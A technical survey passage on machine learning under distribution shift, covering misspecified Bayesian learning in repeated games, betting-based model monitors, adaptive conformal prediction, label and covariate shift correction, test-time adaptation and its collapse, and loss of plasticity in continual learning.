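A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, and its model is misspecified if none of them is true. Under fairly general conditions, its beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The closest hypothesis may still be useless. Suppose a coin alternates between 1,000 flips at 90% heads and 1,000 flips at 10%. After 10,000 flips, a learner that assumes the chance of heads is fixed estimates it at 50%, give or take half a percentage point. That estimate was wrong by 40 points on every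 flip. More data only make the learner more certain of it, because Bayes' rule shifts belief among the hypotheses in the set and can't reject them all.

Game theorists have studied when a set of hypotheses is good enough. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players respond optimally to their beliefs, and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes this condition as requiring players to give positive probability from the outset to the play that eventually occurs. They may think it very unlikely, just as the learner in the coin example could start with odds of a million to one against a change.

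Giving an agent a broader set of hypotheses can't guarantee accurate predictions. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that for every prediction rule, there is an opponent whose play it fails to predict. The opponent plays left if the rule gives "left" a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise, so the rule's probability is wrong by at least one half in every round. A player can learn from only countably many finite histories, but an opponent might continue in uncountably many ways.

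A player could settle for predicting a limited class of opponents, such as those with short memories. Nachbar's main result is that this conflicts with playing well. For example, two players might each believe that the other chooses heads with some fixed probability. Each can learn that probability if the belief is true. But in most games, the best reply is to watch which side the opponent favours and adapt to it. If both players do this, neither chooses heads with a fixed probability, so both beliefs are false.

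The general argument is easiest to follow in matching pennies, where one player wins a coin by matching the other's choice and loses a coin by failing to match:

1. For any strategy *s* without randomness, an opponent's strategy *s′* exists that beats it in every round.
2. A player against *s′* who could predict it would not keep playing *s*, since choosing at random would at least break even on average.
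3. So if *s* is a best reply to the player's beliefs, the player must be too sure that *s′* won't occur to learn to predict it.
4. But *s′* is hardly more complicated than *s*. If the class treats both players alike and includes trivial variants of each strategy, it can't contain *s* and leave out *s′*.

The player therefore can't both predict every opponent in the class and find a best reply in that class. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy can be a best reply only if every non-random strategy it mixes is also one.

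Norman replies that players don't need to predict every strategy in the class, only the play that results when both act optimally. Suppose two players earn something when they choose different sides of a coin and nothing when they choose the same side. If one player keeps choosing heads, an opponent who also chooses heads forever prevents that player from earning anything, but earns nothing either. A player who expects the opponent to act sensibly can therefore ignore this possibility. Norman proves that Bayesian learning can succeed in many such coordination games. The objection still holds in matching pennies, because the opponent profits from being unpredictable.

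Norman's reply depends on the opponent having interests of its own, so an agent can't use it to rule out awkward behaviour by a hinge or the weather, which have no payoff to pursue. But the weather is not chosen to contradict the forecast, so Nachbar's defeating opponent is very unlikely there. Still, no practical set of hypotheses is certain to include the truth, so an agent needs a way to detect when its own set does not.

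### Checking a model from outside

An agent can check its model by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, without asking which hypothesis inside the model is best. The learner who is sure that a coin is fair should expect about 500 heads in the next 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 16. A result of 900 heads would be about 25 standard deviations above that. The learner can detect this discrepancy by counting heads, even though its updating rule does not take it into account.

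An agent that keeps testing its model, with the same chance of a false alarm each time, will eventually get a false alarm. It can limit this risk by betting against the model. The agent starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each observation, on terms that would be fair if the model were right. In that case its expected wealth would never exceed 1, so an alarm set to go off when its wealth reaches 100 would have at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

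In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) apply this to models of how an agent's actions affect its environment. A learned model is almost never exactly right, so they test whether the true probabilities lie within a range. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells, and the model puts the chance that a move succeeds between 65% and 85%. But a wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed 95% of the time and moves left 55%. One possible bet on a move right multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. The bet is fair because, under the model, it multiplies wealth by at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995 on average. With the wind, the monitor's wealth typically grows by about 4.6% per bet and reaches 100 times its starting value after about 103 moves right.

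A monitor can detect only errors that affect what it records. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, which is the middle of the model's range, so a monitor that recorded only successes and failures would never detect the wind. Kurečka and colleagues show that some earlier monitors also miss errors in this way. In 925 test cases, their method, which spreads its wealth over many betting rules, was faster than existing monitors and missed far fewer errors when it received informative features such as the agent's position. Someone has to choose those features, so checking a model also depends on a guess about how it might fail.

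A monitor that bets through a long stable period tends to lose wealth, which it has to win back after a change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona's method divides the initial stake among bettors that start at different times and keep their shares until then, so a bettor that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods when the shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations.

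Their monitor assumes that its observations are independent when there is no shift. Many other monitors require only exchangeability, which means the order of the observations carries no information. An agent that keeps learning can violate both assumptions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that a forecaster's errors can make a monitor's scores depend on each other, and that adaptation can strengthen this dependence. The guarantee against false alarms then no longer applies, even if the outside world has stayed the same.

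An agent doesn't need to respond to every change it detects. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests only for shifts that make a model's performance clearly worse than it was under normal conditions. This suits an agent that needs a lot of resources to relearn, though it gives no warning before the harm begins.

### Adaptive conformal inference

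An agent can also correct for how often its errors occur without identifying their cause. Conformal prediction turns a model's single forecast into a set of plausible outcomes. To miss the true outcome only 10% of the time, the set includes every outcome whose distance from the forecast is no more than the 90th percentile of past errors. This works if the data are exchangeable, but after a shift new errors may be larger than past ones, which would make the set too small.

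Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the percentile after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method currently uses to build its set, and η the step size. With $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens later sets, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ can stay level only if the method misses 10% of the time. It can't drift far, because below 0 the set includes every outcome and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. It follows that, for any sequence of data whatsoever,

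$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\eta}$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the right side equals 181/*T*. After 1,000 steps, the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is below about 28%. After 10,000 steps, the rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, the sets with a fixed percentile missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae's stock far too often. The adaptive sets' miss rate, averaged over two years, stayed within the range that random errors at a 10% rate would produce. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed method failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

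The guarantee doesn't ensure that the sets are useful. A forecaster could include every possible outcome in its set on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, and it would miss exactly 10% of the time without looking at any data. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) therefore measures how far the chance of covering the outcome, given the past, is from the target at each step, and adds up these gaps. This forecaster's chance is 100% on nine days and 0% on the tenth, so with a 90% target its average gap stays at 0.18 a day.

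*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that low ordinary (external) regret does not guarantee the right miss rate when the data are adversarial. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona discuss a simple case in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), where the forecast is wrong by the same amount every time and the set is always slightly wider than it needs to be to contain the true value. If the excess width shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, average regret vanishes, but the miss rate stays at 0% instead of 10%. They prove that a stricter measure, linearized regret, does control the miss rate, and use it to build a method that needs no step size.

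Liang and colleagues combine conformal prediction with drift detection. Their method keeps its threshold fixed for rounds of 3, 9, 27 and more steps, and restarts with short rounds if the miss rate over any recent stretch is too far from the target. The sum of its gaps grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, without advance knowledge of how much the data will change. The proof assumes independent data and uses a very high alarm threshold. With that threshold and a target miss rate of 10%, the method could not signal a drift during its first 9,800 steps even if every prediction missed, although it would still update its prediction sets between rounds.

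## Adapting a trained model to shifted data

A detector can show that new data differ from the old without showing how the model should change. The simplest remedy is to collect labels (the correct answers for the new inputs) and retrain. But labels are often late or expensive. A hospital, for example, may not learn which patients had a disease until months later. Whether a model can adapt without labels depends on what has changed.

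### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* be an input, *y* its label, *p* the distribution of the training data and *q* that of the new data. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes:

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | What a model can correct without new labels |
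|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$, how often each input occurs | $p(y\mid x)$, the label an input should get | Its fit to the new mix of inputs, where training data cover them |
| Label | $p(y)$, how common each label is | $p(x\mid y)$, what the inputs for each label look like | Its estimate of how common each label is, and the predictions that depend on it |
| Concept | $p(y\mid x)$ | In the purest case, $p(x)$ | Nothing, unless something else is known about the change |

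Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that the label shift assumption suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. During a pneumonia epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia, but pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before. So $p(y\mid x)$ changes under label shift too, but the new label frequencies fully determine how. They also note that correction is impossible without some assumption about what changes.

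### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a model can reuse its old labelled data by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs. It minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where *f* is the model and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. Estimating the ratio *w* takes only unlabelled inputs from both periods. On average, the weighted penalty on the old data equals the ordinary penalty on the new data.

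Suppose a camera's training set has 900 daytime photos and 100 night photos, and the camera now takes half its photos at night. Each night photo gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime photo gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The unequal weights make the average roughly as noisy as one from 360 equally weighted photos. If only one photo in the 1,000 were a night photo, its weight would be 500, and the average would be about as reliable as one from four photos. With no night photos, the method fails because no weighting of daytime photos shows how the model performs at night. Importance weighting therefore requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$.

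### Correcting for label shift

Consider a medical test with a sensitivity of 90% (it detects 90% of ill people) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of healthy people). For 10,000 people, a rise in the disease's prevalence from 1% to 10% has these effects:

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who test positive | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 495 of 9,900 | 450 of 9,000 |
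| Share of all tests that are positive | 5.85% | 13.5% |
| Chance that a positive result means disease | 15% | 67% |

The test works exactly as before, but a doctor who still reads a positive result as a 15% chance of disease is now badly wrong. Lipton and colleagues' method can correct this without knowing who is ill:

1. On the old labelled data, measure the confusion matrix *C*. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of all cases that have output *i* and true label *j*.
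2. Run the model on the new data and record the share $\mu_i$ of each output.
3. Solve $\mu=Cw$ for the weights $w_j=q(j)/p(j)$, which give the change in each label's frequency.
4. Retrain the model with each old example weighted by the *w* of its label.

For the medical test, the equations in the third step are

$$0.135=0.009\,w_{\text{ill}}+0.0495\,w_{\text{healthy}},\qquad 0.865=0.001\,w_{\text{ill}}+0.9405\,w_{\text{healthy}}$$

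The solution is $w_{\text{ill}}=10$ and $w_{\text{healthy}}\approx0.91$, so the disease has become ten times as common. We can update the model's predictions without retraining it by multiplying its old probabilities by these weights and rescaling them to sum to 1. For a positive result, the weighted values are $0.154\times10=1.54$ for ill and $0.846\times0.91\approx0.77$ for healthy, so the new probability of illness is $1.54/(1.54+0.77)\approx67\%$.

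The model's outputs must differ enough between labels, though the model doesn't have to be accurate. With this test, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive results shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.2 points. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 55%, the same error would shift the estimate by 20 points. Every label must also occur in the old data, so the method can't detect a new disease. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative based on maximum likelihood, which treats the model's predicted probabilities as the true ones.

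### Why unlabelled inputs can't reveal concept shift

Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common in both of these worlds:

- World A: the label equals the input.
- World B: the label is the opposite of the input.

A method that uses only inputs receives the same data in World A and World B, so it makes the same predictions in both. If it is right 95% of the time in World A, it is right 5% of the time in World B. More unlabelled data can't help distinguish the two worlds, but a single label would be enough here because there are only two possibilities.

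A change of goals can have the same effect. When a regulator redefines which payments count as suspicious, the payments themselves may look the same as before.

### Preparing for foreseen shifts

Engineers can also train a model for shifts they expect. In robust training, they distort the training data, for example by adding noise to images, while keeping the labels. In domain randomisation, they train the model in a simulator and pick friction, mass, lighting and sensor delay at random from chosen ranges for each run. Ideally, the real robot then behaves like one of the simulated ones, but the training helps only with conditions within those ranges.

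Behdin and colleagues object that domain randomisation assumes training can close the gap between simulation and reality, when policies still need real data to perform reliably. Preparation can greatly reduce how much real data they need. In one case they cite, a robot learned to grasp objects from 5,000 real samples instead of 580,000.

Meta-learning prepares a model to adapt quickly instead of preparing one policy for every condition. In a common version, training repeats the following steps:

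1. Draw a task *k* from a collection of related tasks.
2. Adjust the starting weights θ using a few examples from the task.
3. Measure the adjusted model's error on other examples from the same task.
4. Change the starting weights so that this error would have been lower.

With a single adjustment of step size α, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\sum_k L_k^{\text{other}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_k^{\text{few}}(\theta)\big)$$

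where $L_k^{\text{few}}$ and $L_k^{\text{other}}$ are the errors on the two sets of examples.

The benefit depends on new tasks resembling the old ones. Suppose a learner has met many coins, and half of them land heads 90% of the time while the other half do so 10% of the time. After a new coin lands heads once, the learner can estimate an 82% chance of heads on the next flip, whereas a learner that considers every bias equally likely estimates 67%. But if the new coin is fair, the experienced learner keeps switching between near-certainty that the bias is 90% and near-certainty that it is 10%.

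### Tent and entropy minimisation

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, with nothing but the unlabelled inputs it receives. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a classifier by making its predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class *c*. A prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% against 10% has 0.33. Tent processes inputs in batches:

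1. In each normalisation layer of the network, it rescales the signals using the mean and spread of the current batch instead of those from training.
2. The network makes its predictions.
3. Tent computes their average entropy and adjusts the scale and offset of each normalised signal to reduce it. These settings make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.
4. The adjusted network processes the next batch.

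The approach relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise and blur, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the first step alone. A network trained on adversarial noise had an error of 50.2% and did better than Tent only on the noise corruptions, the kind it was trained for. Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers.

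Entropy reaches its minimum of zero when a network gives every image the same class with complete confidence. If early predictions are wrong, Tent makes the network more certain of them, and the next update starts from that altered network. Eventually the network may assign all inputs to a few classes, which researchers call collapse. The first step, which subtracts the batch average, can also cause problems. If a batch mixes foggy and night-time images, its average fits neither condition. If a batch contains only zebras, subtracting the average removes much of what makes them look like zebras.

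*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) exposed collapse with streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gave way to another. On the easiest streams, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for the frozen network. A method with a meta-learned adaptation objective averaged 0.4%. Restoring the network's original weights every 1,000 steps gave 49.3%, better than every competing method. An agent can restore its weights this way even if it cannot reset its environment.

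### Evaluations on long streams

Many later methods use a teacher and a student, two copies of the same network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether this prevents collapse. They repeated four standard test sequences 20 times each and added the gradually changing streams from *RDumb*. With batches of 64 images, the frozen networks averaged 36.4% accuracy across the five benchmarks and Tent 17.4%. The researchers also ran each teacher-student method with a teacher that never changed:

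| Method | Moving teacher | Fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 38.2% | 50.4% |
| CoTTA | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| RoTTA | 38.1% | 46.1% |
| PETAL | 41.1% | 44.5% |

A moving teacher gradually absorbs the student's errors. If it keeps 99.9% of its weights at each step, the original network's share of them falls below 0.01% after 10,000 steps. Including tests with batches of 10, the methods with moving teachers fell at least a point below the frozen network in 21 of 40 cases, while those with fixed teachers did so in three.

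A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, using one reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. Periodically restoring the original weights averaged 53.3% across the benchmarks at the larger batch size, more than any method in the table. But four of the five streams repeat the same material, so they test how long a method keeps working more than how it responds to something new.

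Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, made the timing of changes less predictable. On the hardest gradual streams, they drew the length of each corruption at random from 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches. They compared restoring all weights on a schedule with their own method, which restores some layers when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. Both build on an existing method called ROID:

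| Method | Fixed lengths | Random lengths |
|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| With scheduled restoration | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| With restoration when needed | 21.2% | 21.6% |

The schedule helped when the changes were regular and slightly hurt when they were not. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also gained 2 to 3 percentage points over scheduled restoration by restoring weights when a test detected drift. But as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, predictions concentrated on a few classes may mean either that the network is collapsing or that the stream contains fewer classes.

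### Natural shift over time

Artificial corruptions leave the correct label unchanged, so they mostly test covariate shift. Natural change is often harder to adapt to. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, trained networks on older images and tested them on later ones. The tasks were to classify school portraits by gender, product photos by category and satellite images by land use. The researchers either shuffled the test images or sorted them by class, which adds an extreme label shift. Their own method, STAD, leaves most of the network alone and tracks how the typical features of each class drift:

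| | Portraits | Products | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 81.3% | 56.6% | 68.9% |
| Tent, shuffled | 84.5% | 45.7% | 67.9% |
| Tent, sorted by class | 70.5% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| STAD, shuffled | 85.5% | 56.7% | 68.9% |
| STAD, sorted by class | 84.5% | 62.1% | 86.3% |

STAD avoided Tent's losses, but when the images were shuffled, it clearly outperformed the frozen network only on the portraits. Most real streams are less extreme than one sorted by class, but their consecutive inputs often resemble each other. *ADVMEM* (2025) added corruptions to sequences of video frames that follow one object, and most adaptation methods lost a lot of accuracy on them.

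Recent tests on natural shifts have found no single best method. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) took models trained on one collection of face images and adapted them to collections made by other teams. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%, but entropy methods did best only when the new images were clean. The shift was between datasets and did not continue over time. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that updating normalisation layers works well for corruptions and less well for natural shifts. Without labels, a user can't easily find out which method suits the current shift. Settings such as the learning rate are also hard to choose without labels, as *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) notes for medical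 images.

Adapting a model to shifted data is difficult even with labels from the past. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, collected images from 546 fixed wildlife cameras and divided them into periods of at least 30 days. After each period, they retrained a model on all labelled images so far and tested it on the next period. On 20 representative cameras, the original model averaged 75.8% accuracy and the retrained model 53.2%. Changing fewer weights and compensating for rare species raised the retrained model's accuracy to 82.2%. A model trained with labels from every period, including future ones, reached 90.4%. Scarce and unbalanced data caused part of the failure of simple retraining. Even with labels from every period, simple retraining left the model worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras.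 Simple rules for predicting whether an update would help did about as well as guessing.

Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) compared nine methods on ImageNet-C under deadlines, penalties for delay and limited computing budgets. The method that won most often without time limits did not win in 211 of 240 tests with these constraints.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) treats test-time adaptation as a temporary solution, after which a model may need retraining. It proposes a monitor that uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors and limits false alarms, as long as uncertainty stays sufficiently related to error. The monitor can still miss a concept shift, because a model that was confident and right before the shift can be just as confident when it is wrong afterward.

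### What each method assumes will stay fixed

| Method | What must stay fixed | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The right label for each input, and the range of inputs | Inputs unlike any in training |
| Label-shift correction | What each class looks like, and the list of classes | A disease with new symptoms |
| Robust training and domain randomisation | The range of conditions | A hinge stiffer than any in the simulator |
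| Meta-learning | The family of tasks | A fair coin among biased ones |
| Tent | The link between confidence and accuracy, and batches that represent current conditions | Confident errors, or a batch with one class |
| Fixed teachers and restored weights | The usefulness of the original model | Drift that makes the original model useless |

Someone has to choose an assumption about the shift before knowing what will change, and an unpredictable change can break any of these assumptions, or several at once. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine covariate and label shift.

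The medical test shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a laboratory sees its share of positive results rise from 5.85% to 13.5% and has no other information. If the disease has spread, a positive result now means a 67% chance of illness. If clinics have begun to forward more of their positive results, the shift is in the inputs and the chance is still 15%. If a faulty batch of tests has lowered the specificity to about 87%, prevalence is still 1% and the chance is 7%. The confusion-matrix method would give a prevalence of 10% in all three cases. The laboratory could tell them apart by properly examining 100 of the people who tested positive, since it would find about 67, 15 or 7 cases of the disease.

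## Keeping neural networks able to learn: forgetting and loss of plasticity

Even with correct labels and rewards, an agent's neural network may fail to learn a new skill, or may lose an old one in the process. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data destroys a skill the network already had. In loss of plasticity, the network becomes worse at learning anything new. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, if a network learns to recognise animals and then trains on vehicles, it has forgotten if it can no longer recognise animals, and has lost plasticity if it learns vehicles less well than a new network of the same size would.

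Fixing either forgetting or loss of plasticity can worsen the other, because old and new skills share the same weights. For example, freezing every weight prevents all forgetting but also stops all learning, while giving every weight a new random value restores the network's original plasticity but erases everything it had learned.

### Memory and the stability-plasticity trade-off

Kumar and colleagues express this trade-off in terms of information. Let $U_t$ be everything the agent stores after step *t*, $O_t$ its latest observation and *F* all its future observations. If the agent makes the best possible predictions from what it stores, and the statistics of the process stay stable, its long-run prediction error is

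$$\underbrace{I(F;\,U_{t-1}\mid U_t,O_t)}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{I(F;\,O_t\mid U_t)}_{\text{implasticity}}$$

Here $I(F;X\mid Y)$ is the information that *X* gives about *F* beyond what *Y* gives. The forgetting term measures useful information that the agent stored and then lost. The implasticity term measures useful information in the latest observation that the agent failed to store.

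For example, suppose an agent with one bit of memory has stored whether machine A is faulty, and now observes whether machine B is. If both facts will matter and neither reveals the other, the agent must lose one of them. If machine A has been scrapped, the agent can overwrite the old fact without harm, because *F* no longer depends on it.

The step size of a tracking estimate controls the same trade-off. With unlimited precision, such an estimate forgets nothing. If the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the observation, the new estimate and the observation together determine the old one. Rounding destroys this information. Kumar and colleagues calculated the errors for an agent that can retain about 2.9 bits about its past. Over most of the range, a larger step size reduced implasticity and increased forgetting. The best step size did not depend on the agent's memory capacity.

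This account describes an ideal agent that is short of memory. But a network that has lost plasticity often has enough capacity, since a new network of the same size could learn the task, and training no longer uses that capacity well.

### Replay, elastic weight consolidation and separate parameters

Replay protects old skills by mixing stored examples into each update. Kumar and colleagues trained their agents on 16 new examples and 16 stored ones at a time. An agent can keep a fair sample of its past in a buffer with room for *B* examples by storing the *t*-th example with probability *B*/*t* and overwriting a random old one. After a billion examples, a buffer of a million holds one in a thousand. Old examples can also become wrong. If the right answers changed after the first 900,000 of a million examples, about 90% of the examples in such a buffer still have the old answers.

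Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no stored examples. After learning task A with weights θ\*, the network learns task B by minimising

$$L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

$L_B$ is the error on task B, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how strongly a small change in weight *i* alters the network's predictions on task A. Suppose λ is 1, the weight is 0 after task A, and the error on task B is $\tfrac12(\theta_i-1)^2$, so training on task B alone would move the weight to 1. With the penalty, it stops at $1/(1+F_i)$, which is 0.91 for an unimportant weight with $F_i=0.1$ and 0.1 for an important one with $F_i=9$.

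The penalties from many tasks add up to a single quadratic penalty, so the method needs only two extra numbers per weight, however long the agent lives. But the weights become harder and harder to move, so preventing forgetting can cause a loss of plasticity. If 99 earlier tasks each give a weight an importance of 1 and hold it at 0, a new task of the same importance moves it only 1% of the way to the best value for that task. The method also requires known boundaries between tasks, which a gradual change such as rust doesn't have.

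Giving each task its own parameters completely prevents forgetting, but the network grows with the number of tasks. Something also has to choose the right parameters for each input. Kumar and colleagues describe a mixture of experts, in which a gating network scores a set of smaller networks and uses the one with the highest score. The gating network's computation grows with the number of experts. Once memory runs out, the agent has to overwrite an expert and so decide what to forget.

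### The experiments that established loss of plasticity

Researchers first reported loss of plasticity around 2000, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) provided the first systematic evidence for modern networks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to learn to tell two of the 1,000 classes apart. It made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a drop in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning.

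Networks trained with backpropagation, the standard method, correctly classified up to 88% of test images on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as or worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to distinguish five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

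The most dramatic result came from reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, the algorithm that also failed in the Continuing Swimmer experiment. With constant friction, the robot's reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. It started each episode from a standard position, so a lack of resets can't explain the collapse.

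### Dead units, growing weights and shrinking steps

Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in a cheaper task, in which a network classified handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. They found three changes that accompanied the loss of plasticity:

- Units died. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens for every example, its incoming weights receive no gradient and stop changing. At one step size, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks. With Adam, a very widely used optimiser, the share reached about 60%.
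- Weights grew, which can slow learning.
- Units became redundant, so that a few of them could have produced almost the whole output of their layer.

The effect of large weights is clearest in networks whose normalisation layers rescale the signals. Doubling all the weights leaves the output of such a network unchanged, but it halves the gradient. Each update is then half as large and acts on weights twice as large, so the relative change falls to a quarter. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, accordingly use an effective learning rate of

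$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

for plain gradient descent, where η is the nominal step size and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ the overall size of the weights. For Adam and similar optimisers, which rescale the gradient, the divisor is $\lVert\theta\rVert$. A network can therefore almost stop learning even though its nominal step size never changes.

Other researchers study the curvature of the error. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails on a new task, its error no longer curves meaningfully in most of the directions where it once did, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

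No single cause explains all loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, although all three of their measures were about the same with or without it.

### Continual backpropagation and other remedies

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces little-used units as the network learns. After each ordinary gradient update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

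1. It updates the utility *u* of each unit, where *h* is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights:

$$u\leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$$

2. It counts the units that are older than a set age, multiplies their number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it picks the old unit with the lowest utility and gives it new random incoming weights.
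4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the newly initialised unit doesn't disturb the network's output. It also sets the unit's age and utility to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

Continual backpropagation replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001. It performed best on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 classes. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the walking robot improving throughout its 50 million steps.

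The method can still cause forgetting, because utility reflects recent use. If a unit is useful only in winter and outputs zero in summer, its utility falls below 1% of its former value within 500 summer updates. The unit then becomes a candidate for replacement, even if it would be useful again the next winter.

Regularisation changes all the weights a little instead of replacing whole units. L2 regularisation pulls them towards zero, and Shrink and Perturb also adds random noise. *FIRE* (2026) lists penalties that pull weights towards their initial values, which in the simplest form add

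$$\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

to the error, where $\theta_{0,i}$ is the value of weight *i* before any training. Apart from the importance factors, this is the penalty of elastic weight consolidation with a different anchor. One pulls the weights towards what the network has learned, and the other pulls them back to where they were before it had learned anything.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting plasticity requires a random component, but their own results are less clear-cut. L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet the network kept improving with it over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It only partly prevented the loss of plasticity on the shuffled digits, and in the walking task it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

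Normalisation has mixed effects too. In Dohare and colleagues' tests on shuffled digits, it improved accuracy at first but lowered it later, possibly because the weights kept growing, which shrank the effective learning rate. Normalize-and-Project prevents this by adding normalisation layers and rescaling each layer's weights to their original size after every update. Lyle and colleagues also raise the effective learning rate temporarily, either on a schedule or when a CUSUM test on the network's error detects a change. They report that this improved performance on new data in image classification and reinforcement learning. The increase has to be temporary because large steps prevent fine adjustments.

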